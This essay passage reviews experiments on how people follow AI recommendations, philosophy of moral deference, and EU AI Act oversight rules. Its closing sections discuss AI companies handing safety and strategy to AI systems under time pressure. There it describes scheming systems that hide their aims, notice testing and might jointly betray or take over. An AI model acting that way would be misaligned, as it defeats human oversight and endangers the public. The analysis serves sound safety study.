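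| System's accuracy | Her accuracy without explanations | Her accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 80% |
| 67% | 73% | 73% |
| 50% | 70% | 65% |

An explanation that makes every recommendation more convincing therefore helps when the system is usually right and hurts when it is often wrong. This could be why experiments on explanations have produced such different results.

People may follow AI advice too readily even when it comes without an explanation. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) report in *Trust and reliance on AI* that merely knowing advice came from an AI led people to follow it even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment. This often left them worse off and sometimes harmed others.

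### Whether higher stakes make people more careful

The physician has much more to lose than someone solving puzzles online, so might be more careful. In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) tested this with real and fake hotel reviews. Participants judged whether each review was genuine, saw an AI system's verdict, and could then change their answer. The researchers chose the reviews so that the system was wrong about half of them.

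In the first experiment, some of the 85 participants received fixed pay. The others could lose 80 cents of a $2 bonus for each mistake on half of the reviews, and 10 cents of a $1 bonus for each mistake on the rest. With 80 cents at stake, people switched to correct advice more often than those on fixed pay did and were about as good at resisting wrong advice. With 10 cents at stake, they were worse at resisting it.

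The first version of the paper overstated its findings when it concluded that performance pressure improves AI-assisted decisions. Both groups were right only 48% to 49% of the time, no better than a coin toss. The revised version, which also tests a 30-second time limit, reports mixed effects. In its statistical models, more pressure was associated with slightly lower accuracy and a greater tendency to abandon correct answers.

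In the revised version, explanations were also associated with lower accuracy and with people abandoning right answers more often. Some explanations highlighted words that had influenced the system's verdict, sometimes uninformative ones such as "is". ChatGPT wrote others in under 50 words. The researchers told it that a review was genuine or deceptive and asked it to explain why, so it would defend a false verdict as readily as a true one.

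In another paper, *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) asked 52 people to diagnose a bone disease in X-rays of imaginary creatures. They had no time limit and judged 40 images twice, first alone and then with an AI system that was right about 28 of them. In the high-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening and participants could lose a bonus of £4.50. In the other group, the disease was mild and the bonus was £1.50.

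People in the high-stakes group spent longer on each image with AI support, but they over-relied on the AI more and were no more accurate. The table gives the median share of images on which people switched to the AI's answer, counting only images where their first answer differed from the AI's.

| | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | 61% | 58% |
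| High stakes | 67% | 67% |

In both groups, a person's decision to switch was almost no evidence that the AI was right. People judged each image twice, so some of the switches may have been inconsistency rather than a response to the AI.

In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong. In the high-stakes group, Johnson's model estimates imply that extra time made almost no difference, though he draws the stronger conclusion that people who thought longer deferred more to wrong advice. He suggests that the task was hard enough to leave people unsure of their own judgement, and that pressure then led them to defer.

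A larger test of stakes was due to finish on 7 October 2026. According to the AEA RCT Registry entry *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (2026), researchers at Clemson University planned to have 400 people count objects in images, with optional advice from an AI system that is right two-thirds of the time. Each right answer earns 25 cents, and each wrong one loses 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents, depending on the group. Even with the largest penalty, following the AI's advice earns an average of about 4 cents per task. The entry, last updated on 15 September, contains no results. Despite its title, the trial won't show how time pressure changes reliance, because the design varies the penalty but not the time limit.

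### Long series of artificial tasks

One objection to all these experiments is that people who classify dozens of made-up cases for a few dollars may get bored and stop checking the AI's advice, while a physician with a dying patient would keep checking. Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested this in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* They had 47 people read 50 short biographies and guess each person's occupation. An AI system suggested an answer for each biography, and one suggestion in every block of five was wrong.

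People over-relied on the AI more as the series went on. Among those who read all 50 biographies in one session, the fitted rate of following wrong suggestions rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last, and they spent less time on later biographies. But the rate was already close to half at the start, so complacency that built up during the task can't explain most of the over-reliance.

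Other participants read the biographies in ten short sessions, at least an hour apart. If tiredness caused the over-reliance, they should have over-relied less, but on average they over-relied slightly more. This result doesn't rule out tiredness, because the many sessions annoyed them. Over-reliance might also have grown because people came to trust a system that was usually right.

Even if long series cause complacency, the results may still apply to hospitals, where a physician could consult the same system thousands of times a year. She may have learned from hundreds of routine cases to accept whatever appears on the screen, even if she is very careful with a particular patient.

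### Whether people and AI systems do better together

A person who often follows bad advice and rejects good advice could do worse with an AI system than the system would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination tended to do better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

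The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70% of people without it. In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations.

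This doesn't mean that a hospital should hand over every decision on which its AI system does better in tests. Results varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular task. The comparison also slightly favours the better performer, because the researchers identify it after seeing the scores, which depend partly on luck. The review includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it probably leaves out many tests of the newest models. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage.

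People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it fits the physician's situation. The system can search the record for signs of lupus while she examines the patient, and neither has to judge work that the other does better.

Explanations were also associated with larger gains over people working alone. They could still increase over-reliance, because if explanations make people agree more often with a system that is usually right, people will get better results on average but also accept more of the system's mistakes.

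### Arguments and bare recommendations

Most of these experiments are better evidence of how people follow recommendations than of how they judge arguments. The table shows what participants could read besides the AI's answer.

| Study | Reasons given with the answer | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues | One symptom that led to the medicine | 60 seconds, not enforced |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Examples of cells the system had classified | 10 seconds for half of the images |
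| Salatino and colleagues | None described | 15 or 4 seconds |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Estimates of carbohydrates and flavour | None |
| Haduong and Smith | None, highlighted words, or a short text by ChatGPT | 30 seconds in the revised version |
| Johnson | None | None |
| Zhang, Tong and colleagues | None or highlighted words | None |

The symptom in the alien puzzles is a real reason, but players could check it in seconds because all the rules were on the screen. ChatGPT's explanations of hotel reviews are closest to the kind of argument the physician faces, but they were much shorter and addressed a question that people could answer little better than by guessing. The persuasion and debate experiments described earlier used longer arguments, but they didn't compare people who had to decide quickly with people who had plenty of time.

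Applying these results to an argument with thirty steps therefore involves some guesswork. A hurried reader would check fewer steps, so she would probably accept more false conclusions. Or she might skip the argument and treat the conclusion as a bare recommendation, so the argument's quality wouldn't affect her decision. To find out, a hospital could give its physicians old cases, half with arguments for the right diagnosis and half with arguments for a wrong one, and allow ten minutes for some cases and an hour for others. Comparing how often the physicians accepted right and wrong diagnoses under each time limit would show how strongly their being convinced indicates that a diagnosis is right.

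## Moral questions and the right to decide

A hospital could run that test because it eventually learns which diagnoses were right, but for some decisions nobody ever learns which choice was right. Suppose the intensive care unit has one free bed tonight and two patients who will probably die without it. One is 71 and has an 80% chance of surviving if he gets the bed. The other is 34 and has a 60% chance. The AI system recommends giving the bed to the younger patient. The physician accepts both percentages but doesn't know how much age should count.

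Few people would object if someone deciding whose life to save took survival figures from an AI system. But it seems odd to take the system's word on whom to save, even with good reason to think it judges such questions better. Similarly, people happily follow a pharmacist's advice about a dose, but would be puzzled by someone who believed a war was just solely because an ethicist said so. Philosophers call this the puzzle of moral deference.

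### Why moral deference seems odd

The philosopher Sarah McGrath gave two examples in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast. A driver turns left because his wife has a better sense of direction, although turning right seems correct to him. Another man thinks eating meat is fine, but gives it up and calls it immoral because his wife told him it is. It seems strange for the second man to defer to his wife, but not for the driver.

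McGrath calls the man's case pure moral deference, because he has all the relevant information about farming and relies on his wife only for the moral judgement. Deference is impure when it rests on the adviser's greater knowledge of the non-moral facts. For example, a student who believes his history professor about which Nazi was morally the worst is relying on the professor's knowledge of what each one did.

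Advice from an AI system often mixes estimates of probability with judgments about harm. With the harms assumed earlier, steroids were the better choice at a 20% chance of an inflamed heart. If wrongly giving them did 30 units of harm instead of 20, their expected harm would be 0.8 × 30 = 24, against 20 for the clot-dissolving drug, and the physician should choose that drug. So a system that recommends steroids relies on some judgment of how bad each outcome is, even if none of its thirty steps states that judgment. The physician can ask it for the probabilities alone and weigh the harms herself.

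One explanation of the puzzle is that moral questions have no right answers, so nobody can be an expert on them. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) replies that people who believed this should stop making moral judgements. Those who distrust moral testimony think instead that they should make up their own minds.

Her own explanation is that deference doesn't give people moral understanding, which she defines as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an act is right can follow an explanation of it, restate it in their own words and work out the answer in similar cases. A physician who understood why the younger patient should get the bed could also say whether he should still get it if he were 60, or if his chance of survival were only 20%. People acquire these abilities mainly through practice, the way they learn to swim.

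Hills also thinks that an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him to is acting rightly, but his action has no moral worth.

This is a reason for the physician to develop her moral understanding, but a weak reason to rely on it tonight, since what the two patients could lose matters far more than the moral worth of her action. Hills largely accepts this. Just as someone who can't stop at one glass of wine shouldn't copy a temperate person who drinks one, someone with poor moral understanding may do better to find a good adviser and obey.

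McGrath sees nothing wrong in principle with moral deference, but she thinks it is difficult to find the expert. You can check a weather app by going outside, but if two moral philosophers disagree, you have to use your own moral judgement to decide which is more reliable. People with poor judgement will therefore tend to choose poor advisers. McGrath considers the difference between moral and weather advice one of degree, because there is some outside evidence on moral questions too. For example, unrest in a society is a sign that it may be unjust.

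She also suggests looking at past disagreements. If you have usually come to agree with a friend after further thought, you have some reason to trust her on questions where you still disagree. This test is risky with a persuasive AI system, which might persuade you whether it was right or wrong. Since most of the persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured wore off within months, it would be safer to count only changes of mind that last and that remain after you hear the other side.

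According to *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, people are suspicious of moral deference because it resembles deferring to someone no better placed to judge than they are. If so, the suspicion should fade once people have good evidence that an AI system is better at ethics than they are, though this leaves McGrath's problem of how they could get that evidence.

### Reasons to defer anyway

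*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that people rely on moral testimony all the time when they ask for advice. In one example, a couple planning a wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more. They stand to gain if the answer is yes, so they ask a friend who has nothing to gain. If the couple then reconsidered the question themselves, their own interest might lead them to reject good advice. People may also ask because someone else is better at recognising unfairness or racism, as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays.

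Sliwa thinks that when moral deference seems odd, the problem is something other than the deference. In one case, a man phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child. His ignorance is shocking, but given that ignorance, he is right to ask. In another, a woman always consults her mother so that she can blame her mother for any mistake. In other cases, the problem is that the question is controversial. If thoughtful people disagree about eating meat, your answer will depend on which friend you happen to ask. Sliwa compares this to trusting one expert about a painting that some experts call a genuine Monet and others call a fake.

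Controversy explains the war example well, since experts often disagree about whether a war is just. Users of AI systems can also test for controversy by putting the same moral question to several models, in several wordings. If the answers conflict, any one model's answer is weak evidence.

David Enoch goes further in *Moral Deference*, arguing that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of acting wrongly, and that this can make deferring to a moral expert admirable or even obligatory. Suppose the physician would choose the wrong patient 40% of the time and an adviser only 10%. If she decides for herself, she is four times as likely to wrong someone. If a patient died, she could hardly defend her decision to the family by saying that she had wanted to use her own judgement.

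Enoch attributes the oddness to the emotions that usually go with moral judgements. We expect people to respond to the animal's suffering rather than to the bare thought that eating meat is wrong. The man who gave up meat on his wife's word lacks that response, so he seems strange even if she is right.

Enoch's argument is convincing if the physician knows the two error rates. But a hospital can't measure an adviser's error rate on moral questions as it can for diagnoses, so she would have to estimate the 10% using the same moral judgement she is thinking of setting aside.

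### What gives someone authority over a decision

Who may decide is a separate question from whose judgement to believe. Joseph Raz first developed his track-record reasoning to explain when people have a duty to obey, and others later applied it to belief. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that an authority normally has a legitimate claim on you if you would act better on the reasons that already apply to you by following its orders than by relying on your own judgement. For example, you already have reason not to poison your neighbours. If a safety agency knows far more than you about which chemicals are dangerous, you will do better by obeying its rules.

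The authority's orders then replace the reasons it has weighed. Raz suggests, however, that orders may not bind when the authority has made a clear mistake, since people can recognise it without reopening the whole question. He gives the example of adding thirty numbers. If exactly one has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, even though the error may be small. An error of thousands may be impossible to detect without redoing the whole sum. If the system gives the bed to a patient who has refused intensive care, the physician can see the mistake without checking the rest of its argument.

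In a 2006 article, Raz added a second condition, that an authority is legitimate only on matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. Suppose an AI system could choose you a spouse with an 80% chance of a lasting marriage, and your own choice would have a 60% chance. You might still reasonably want to choose for yourself, because an arranged marriage would be a different kind of marriage to you. Few people feel the same need to decide for themselves what level of lead in drinking water is safe.

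The condition gives different results for different hospital decisions. The physician has little claim to make a worse choice between two patients just so that she can make it herself. But suppose a patient can take a drug that kills one person in ten and cures the rest, or do without it and be short of breath for life. Even if the system has exact information about both outcomes and is good at predicting which he would prefer, the decision is still his, because it concerns his own body and what he wants from his life.

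David Estlund raises a different objection in *Democratic Authority* (2008). The case for rule by those who know best, which he calls epistocracy, depends on three claims:

1. Political questions have better and worse answers.
2. Some people know the answers better than others.
3. Those people are therefore entitled to rule.

Estlund accepts the first two for the sake of argument but rejects the third, because a person can be right without having authority over others. He thinks political power is legitimate only if its justification is acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise enough to rule. He also warns that a group chosen for its knowledge may have hidden biases that do more harm than its knowledge does good.

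Neither point prevents the physician from taking the system's advice, since she remains free to refuse it. Estlund's objection applies when someone imposes the system's judgement on others. If a government let an AI system decide which regions received hospitals, it would need some justification besides the system's accuracy, such as a law that citizens could repeal. Bostrom's principle of deferring to a superintelligence doesn't provide that justification either. Even if people should believe everything a superintelligence tells them, it doesn't follow that it may make their decisions.

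Estlund allows for authority that people haven't agreed to. If a flight attendant tells a passenger to help with the injured after a plane crash, it would be wrong of him to refuse, and Estlund argues that this can bind him as if he had agreed. An AI system that coordinated a rescue might have a similar claim for an hour or two. But the claim would rest on an urgent shared task and end with it, so it would not give the system authority to run the airline.

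### Artificial moral advisers

*AI as IA* (2025) describes two of the AI systems that philosophers have proposed for giving moral advice. In 2018, Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an adviser that would be better informed, and better at processing information, than any human moral expert. In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed one that would act like Socrates, questioning users so that they think more carefully.

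Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser would work from principles the user chose. This partly avoids pure moral deference, because the user supplies the values and the system works out what they imply. But it also makes the adviser less useful to people with bad values. Sliwa imagines an extremist called Ron who wants to kill a woman because he is angry with her, and asks his rabbi whether he may. An adviser that took Ron's principles as given might fail to correct him when he most needed it.

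The Socratic design fits Hills's account better, because practice in answering questions can build understanding. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* similarly argues that a cooperative exchange, unlike simple deference, can be a source of moral understanding. Such exchanges take time, so the physician would have to practise on old cases during a quiet week rather than start a dialogue tonight about the bed.

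*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies of how people respond to moral advice from language models. Participants considered everyday dilemmas between helping themselves and helping others. In the first study, they rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models, but the models' advice persuaded them just as much. In the second, a model that had earlier given inappropriate and tangential advice was no less persuasive than one that had given good advice. In the third, recommendations with good reasons were no more persuasive than recommendations without any, but absurd reasons may have made a recommendation less persuasive.

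Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to individual responses if the advice seems good enough. The second study is more worrying because it suggests that people ignored evidence of unreliability they had just seen. The third is harder to interpret because participants may already know the reasons for helping in a familiar dilemma about selfishness. A bare recommendation could therefore change their minds by reminding them of those reasons, without any deference. A dilemma with unfamiliar considerations would better distinguish deference from this reminding effect.

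People's reported trust may therefore be a poor guide to what they do. Other research at the same university found that people expect AI systems to give utilitarian advice, which aims at the best total outcome, and trust them less for it. According to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, trust depends on both the system's accuracy and whether people are comfortable with its kind of moral reasoning.

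### Whether deference could become a duty

Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* sets out and then rejects the argument that if an AI system reliably made better moral decisions than people, refusing to follow it might be wrong. The title comes from a 2024 meme about teenagers who carry an AI system everywhere and constantly ask it what to do.

The argument for deferring to an AI system on moral questions starts from human failings. People care more about one identifiable victim than about thousands of statistical ones. Their moral intuitions evolved for life in small tribes. They fail to coordinate on problems such as climate change, and they often choose badly by their own standards. If a system did better on all these counts, anyone who cared about results would seem obliged to defer to it.

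Cosmos Institute replies that a good life consists partly in making choices and learning from mistakes, so a person who received perfect decisions from a machine would never develop. This reply is good for choices about one's own life, and it supports Raz's second condition, but it is much weaker for choices about other people. A teenager who takes the wrong job learns from a mistake that mainly affects him, whereas a physician who gives the bed to the wrong patient learns from a mistake that harms someone else.

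Two of Cosmos Institute's other objections apply more widely. The first is that if we have almost no idea what the best future would look like, as some defenders of deference say, then they can't be confident that maximising expected value is the right rule to give the system. The second is that if a system influences what people want, their later satisfaction is poor evidence that it chose well.

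Following a single adviser also removes variety in decisions. If a thousand hospitals use the same system, a mistaken view about age in that system affects patients at all of them, rather than just one physician's patients. People would also be less likely to notice the mistake, because no hospital would be doing anything different.

Critics add that people who defer will lose the ability to judge for themselves, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. There is little evidence yet on how often this happens. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports that most of the literature on the subject is conceptual, and mentions one quasi-experimental classroom study, which found a modest effect.

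Even if deferring to an adviser weakens a person's own moral judgment, she may still decide correctly more often overall. Suppose a physician who judges 80% of moral questions correctly starts following an adviser that is right 90% of the time, and after some years her own rate falls to 65%. If the adviser is unavailable for one decision in ten, she will be right 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 65% = 87.5% of the time, up from 80%. Deferring would make her less accurate overall only if she had to decide alone in more than 40% of cases.

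The calculation leaves out her role in checking the adviser. If a system that recommends doses gets worse, patients' test results will show it even if every doctor has forgotten the right dose. Loss of skill is more dangerous on moral questions, because people have to rely mainly on their own moral judgement to notice that an adviser has got worse. A hospital could reduce this danger by having staff decide some cases first and then compare their reasons with the system's.

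### Human oversight under Article 14

The EU's AI Act will require people to remain able to overrule many AI systems. Article 14 of the Act applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, policing and medical devices. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The article lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. It sets no minimum time for oversight, but some of these abilities take more time to exercise than others.

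| What the overseer must be able to do | Whether ten seconds per decision is enough |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions | For obvious malfunctions, if she has had training |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Perhaps, though awareness doesn't give her time to check |
| Interpret its output correctly | Only if the output is short and familiar |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | She can press the button but may have no time to find a reason |
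| Stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Yes, if there is a safe state |

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force six days before that date and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring systems, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that EU safety law already covers. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes.

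Article 14 places its duty on the company that builds the system, so a person with ten seconds to decide doesn't break it by approving too quickly. Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital could train its staff, give them full authority to reject the system's recommendations and still send them cases faster than they can read them. It would be hard to call this effective oversight, though no court has yet decided how much time the law requires.

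Seconds can be enough for an overseer to stop a machine when something looks wrong, if stopping does little harm, but not to judge whether each recommendation is right. Suppose a system makes 2,400 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, 120 of them wrong. One reviewer has 12 seconds for each. She could instead spend two minutes on each of 240. A random 240 would contain only about 12 of the errors. If half the errors were among the 240 recommendations about which the system was least confident, she would see 60 by reviewing those. The hospital would then have to admit that nobody reviews the other 2,160, but that is more honest than recording a human approval for each.

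The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

People usually hold someone responsible for a decision only if she could have known better and acted differently. A reviewer with ten seconds to decide often could do neither, yet her name is on the approval. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An organisation may keep a person in the process mainly to have someone to blame.

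The AI system can't take the physician's place. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) leaves open whether exercising authority requires the capacity for moral responsibility, which AI systems arguably lack, but notes that people may treat a system as having authority anyway. If they do, responsibility should fall on those who chose the system and set the time limit. In the hospital bed case, those are the managers who decided whether the physician would have ten minutes or ten seconds, a decision they could have considered for months.

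## Handing strategic decisions to AI systems in a hurry

The hospital's managers had months to decide how long the physician would get, but an AI company could face a decision for which months are too short. Suppose a company has the most capable AI systems and is six months ahead of a less careful rival. Its leaders fear that systems far more capable than people could escape human control, and they want to find a way to prevent this before the rival builds such systems. The company's AI systems can do safety research and plan strategy much faster than its staff can read the results. The leaders can have people check the work, which may use up the six months, or they can let the systems proceed without that check.

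The six months are the company's lead time before a rival or an outside danger takes the choice away. Its leaders are in much the same position as the physician with her thirty steps, except that their mistake could harm everyone and might be irreversible.

### Trust handoff and decision handoff

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about the future of AI, distinguishes two kinds of handoff that leaders might make in its 2026 draft *Types of Handoff to AIs*. In a trust handoff, AI systems could do serious harm if they chose to, so people rely on them not to. In a decision handoff, AI systems make the decisions in practice, even if a human formally approves them.

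People can hand over both trust and decisions to an AI system on a small scale. A programmer who uses AI-written code without reading it hands over some trust, because the system could have hidden security flaws in the code. If she also accepts every suggestion that doesn't look absurd within two seconds, she has handed over most decisions about her program. A hospital that let an AI system manage its patients' treatment would hand over both, because the system would make the treatment decisions and could kill patients.

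The draft compares a decision handoff to a kingdom with a child king and a trusted vizier. The king's word is law, but anyone predicting whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour would learn more from studying the vizier. Similarly, a company's leaders could keep the power to refuse an AI system's proposals and still have handed over the decisions if they never find a reason to refuse.

A reader of the draft suggested a less obvious case, a president who makes all his own decisions but bases them on briefings written by an AI system. He may have handed over much of the judgement without noticing, like the judge in the earlier example, where the prosecutor chose what to investigate. His approval rate wouldn't show whether he had, because even if he accepts 98 of 100 recommendations, he might have reached the same 98 conclusions alone. His staff could learn more by having an AI system and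 a human team brief separate groups of officials on the same question. If the officials' decisions depend heavily on which briefing they read, whoever writes the briefings has much of the power.

Leaders can trust AI systems without letting them make the major decisions. AI systems might run a company's data centres and be able to seize them, while executives still debate strategy and give orders that the systems obey. Handing over major decisions without trusting the systems is harder, because people would have to watch the systems closely enough to stop them from doing serious harm even if they tried.

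A trustworthy AI system can still be a poor decision-maker. The draft gives the example of a nonprofit's board hiring a chief executive. One candidate would never lie to the board and would always obey it, but he is much more willing to take risks than its members are. If they hire him, he may ruin the organisation through risky decisions, even though he never deceives them. So a company with good evidence that its AI systems don't deceive anyone still needs separate evidence that they would make good decisions.

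The AI Futures Project expects most leaders to hand over trust to AI systems too early, while the risks still outweigh the benefits, and to hand over decisions too late, when human approval adds only delay. It isn't confident about this, partly because the hiring example shows why leaders might sensibly keep decisions for longer.

### Greenblatt's case for deferring in a rush

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published by Redwood Research in February 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers what a company should do if it has little time and can't get more. By deferring he means having AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors and making them safe, deal with outside dangers such as rival projects, and make the strategic decisions. This is close to a complete decision handoff on safety within one company. It is also a trust handoff, because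 people couldn't stop the systems if they turned against the company.

Greenblatt would still keep people in charge of long-run questions of value, such as how to govern the Earth. Greenblatt also wants the AI systems to obey a human institution, be honest with it and let it modify them.

For a hurried handover to work, the AI systems must not be scheming, that is, secretly pursuing their own aims while pretending to share their developers'. They must also be wise and competent at work that nobody can easily check, such as choosing a safety strategy. Greenblatt mostly treats scheming as a separate problem and assumes that developers have dealt with it, so his argument is much weaker for a company that hasn't.

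Greenblatt would defer only to systems slightly above the minimum capability for this work, which he puts at roughly the level of top human experts. He thinks more capable systems are more likely to scheme, are harder to supervise during training, and would do more damage if stolen. He argues that the weaker systems could still be fast enough, since they might already run more than 30 times as fast as people. They could also study whether to hand over to a more capable successor.

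The first systems don't have to be perfect if they improve the next ones. Greenblatt hopes for what he calls a "Basin of Good Deference", a state in which each system makes its successor more trustworthy, wiser and more competent than itself. Suppose the first system makes 10 serious mistakes in every 1,000 decisions. The tenth successor makes about 1 if each system makes 20% fewer than the one before, and about 62 if each makes 20% more. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but he doesn't know how hard it is to reach. Developers might not know whether they had reached it, because many of the mistakes would be in work they can't check.

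Making each successor trustworthy takes extra effort, which a careless rival can skip. Suppose the rival could reach a decisive level of capability in two months, and the careful company's systems need three months to reach it safely. Those systems then need a lead of at least one month, unless they can slow the rival down. Greenblatt guesses that systems with a good start have a "pretty high chance (>90%?)" of managing the dangers with a lead of about that length.

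The question mark is his, and the 90% figure applies only after a good start. If the company has a 60% chance of a good start, and a bad start leads to success 10% of the time, the overall chance of success is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%.

The company has to divide its lead time between preparing the AI systems and leaving them time to work. The table shows how this might look with a six-month lead. Its figures are invented, except for the 90%, and it assumes that a bad start always leads to failure.

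| Months people spend preparing | Months left for the systems | Chance of a good start | Chance of success after a good start | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 40% | 98% | 39% |
| 3 | 3 | 60% | 96% | 58% |
| 5 | 1 | 75% | 90% | 68% |
| 6 | 0 | 80% | 20% | 16% |

If a month is enough for the systems, people should use most of the lead time to prepare them, as Greenblatt recommends. If the systems need three months, a company that leaves them only one has probably made a fatal mistake. The company may not be able to tell beforehand how much time the systems need.

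Greenblatt warns that deferring in a rush is very risky, and he would much prefer to buy more time. But he thinks a company with very little time might have reason to defer even to systems that are probably scheming. Suppose the chance of avoiding disaster is 15% if the company hands over and 5% if its rival overtakes it. Handing over will probably fail, but it is still the better choice, only because urgency has made the alternative worse, as in the example with signals.

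A company could also hand strategic decisions to AI systems and then ignore their advice. Its leaders might order the systems to go as fast as possible because they think the systems are biased towards caution. Greenblatt imagines leaders who would rather have a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% risk of an AI takeover, than a 20% chance of building it with no such risk. Leaders might also train the systems not to call the company reckless, which would damage the judgement they were supposed to defer to.

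### The argument for handing over early

One of Greenblatt's readers has broken his reasoning into premises and put rough numbers on them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The company has three months, and the necessary work would take people 25 to 125 years. The work therefore has to go 100 to 500 times as fast.
2. If people check the work, AI systems can speed it up only about tenfold.
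3. Without these checks, systems that reason as well as top human experts could work fast enough.
4. Weaker systems are less likely to scheme than stronger ones.
5. So the company should hand over as soon as its systems reason about as well as top experts, without making them wait for people to check their work.

The estimate of 25 to 125 years is a guess about discoveries that nobody has made yet. If the work would take people only 2.5 years, a tenfold speedup would cut that to three months with people still checking everything, and there would be no case for an early handoff.

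The tenfold limit on checked work is also a guess. It is plausible when a checker has to learn a new field, which can be nearly as hard as doing the research. Debate between AI systems might help, but it has the limits described earlier. Other results, like the factors of 8,633, are much easier to check than to find. Suppose nine-tenths of 25 years' work is easy to check and goes 500 times as fast, while the rest goes ten times as fast. The easily checked part takes 16 days and the rest takes three months, so the company nearly meets its deadline with human checking. But nine-tenths may be far too generous, because the estimate is mainly about work that is hard to check. And if the whole task would take people 125 years, the hard-to-check tenth alone would take 15 months.

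The estimate of how fast unchecked systems could work multiplies several advantages. They might think 50 times as fast as people, and working around the clock would give another factor of 3. Having 100,000 copies instead of 1,000 researchers might give a factor of 10. The product is 1,500, three times the largest speedup the argument requires. But research also needs experiments, and extra thinking doesn't always speed them up. If 1% of 25 years' work is experiments that must run one after another at normal speed, they will take the whole three months.

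Greenblatt guesses that judgement at the level of top experts is good enough. But these experts disagree strongly over what to do about AI, so some of them must be badly wrong. A system that reasons as well as they do could make the same mistakes with nobody checking. He replies that the systems would have enough labour to test many of the disputed claims and pursue several strategies at once. This would help with disputes that evidence can settle in the time available, but a choice such as whether to confront a rival may allow only one attempt.

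It is also uncertain whether weaker systems are less likely to scheme. A stronger system may be better at hiding its aims and at noticing when someone is testing it. But it may also learn from fewer examples, so developers could choose them more carefully and accidentally teach it fewer bad habits. Either way, a weaker system takes less time to develop, which leaves more time for testing.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's estimate that a month could be enough. He compares systems that work 20 and 500 times as fast as people, and says the faster ones aren't needed at first. At 20 times human speed, 25 years of work takes 15 months, so the first systems could succeed in one month only if they didn't have to finish the work themselves. Greenblatt expects that they could gain more time, for example by negotiating with rivals, and hand over to faster successors. The plan therefore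 depends heavily on whether those successors are trustworthy.

### Ways to pass on the task

Joshua Clymer, another AI safety researcher, describes three strategies for replacing human safety researchers. A company could build one AI system that does everything needed to create safe superintelligence. It could build a system that only has to create a more capable successor, which then takes over the task. Or it could use a system as an adviser and ask that system whether to trust it with one of those jobs. Clymer thinks a company should ideally combine the three strategies.

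Asking a system whether to trust it can be useful, even though it seems circular. An honest system that knows it isn't ready will say no, so a yes makes that case less likely. A deceptive system will also say yes, so the answer doesn't protect against deception. Clymer therefore wants the system to run experiments and give reasons that people can check, at least in part.

Clymer compares a handoff with the human oversight it would replace. People can leak secrets, miss errors and approve things when they are tired. Replacing people with AI systems improves safety if the systems are at least as capable and trustworthy throughout the task. Developers could test capability by leaving all safety research from 2024 out of a system's training data and seeing whether it rediscovers that year's results. Clymer expects trustworthiness to be harder to verify.

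A staff made up of copies of one AI system can be more dangerous than a human staff, even if the system is as trustworthy as the average person. Suppose each of 1,000 human employees has a 1% chance of betraying the company, independently of the others. About 10 will betray it, and the other 990 may be able to stop them. If 1,000 copies of one system share the same aims, there may be a 1% chance that all of them betray the company together.

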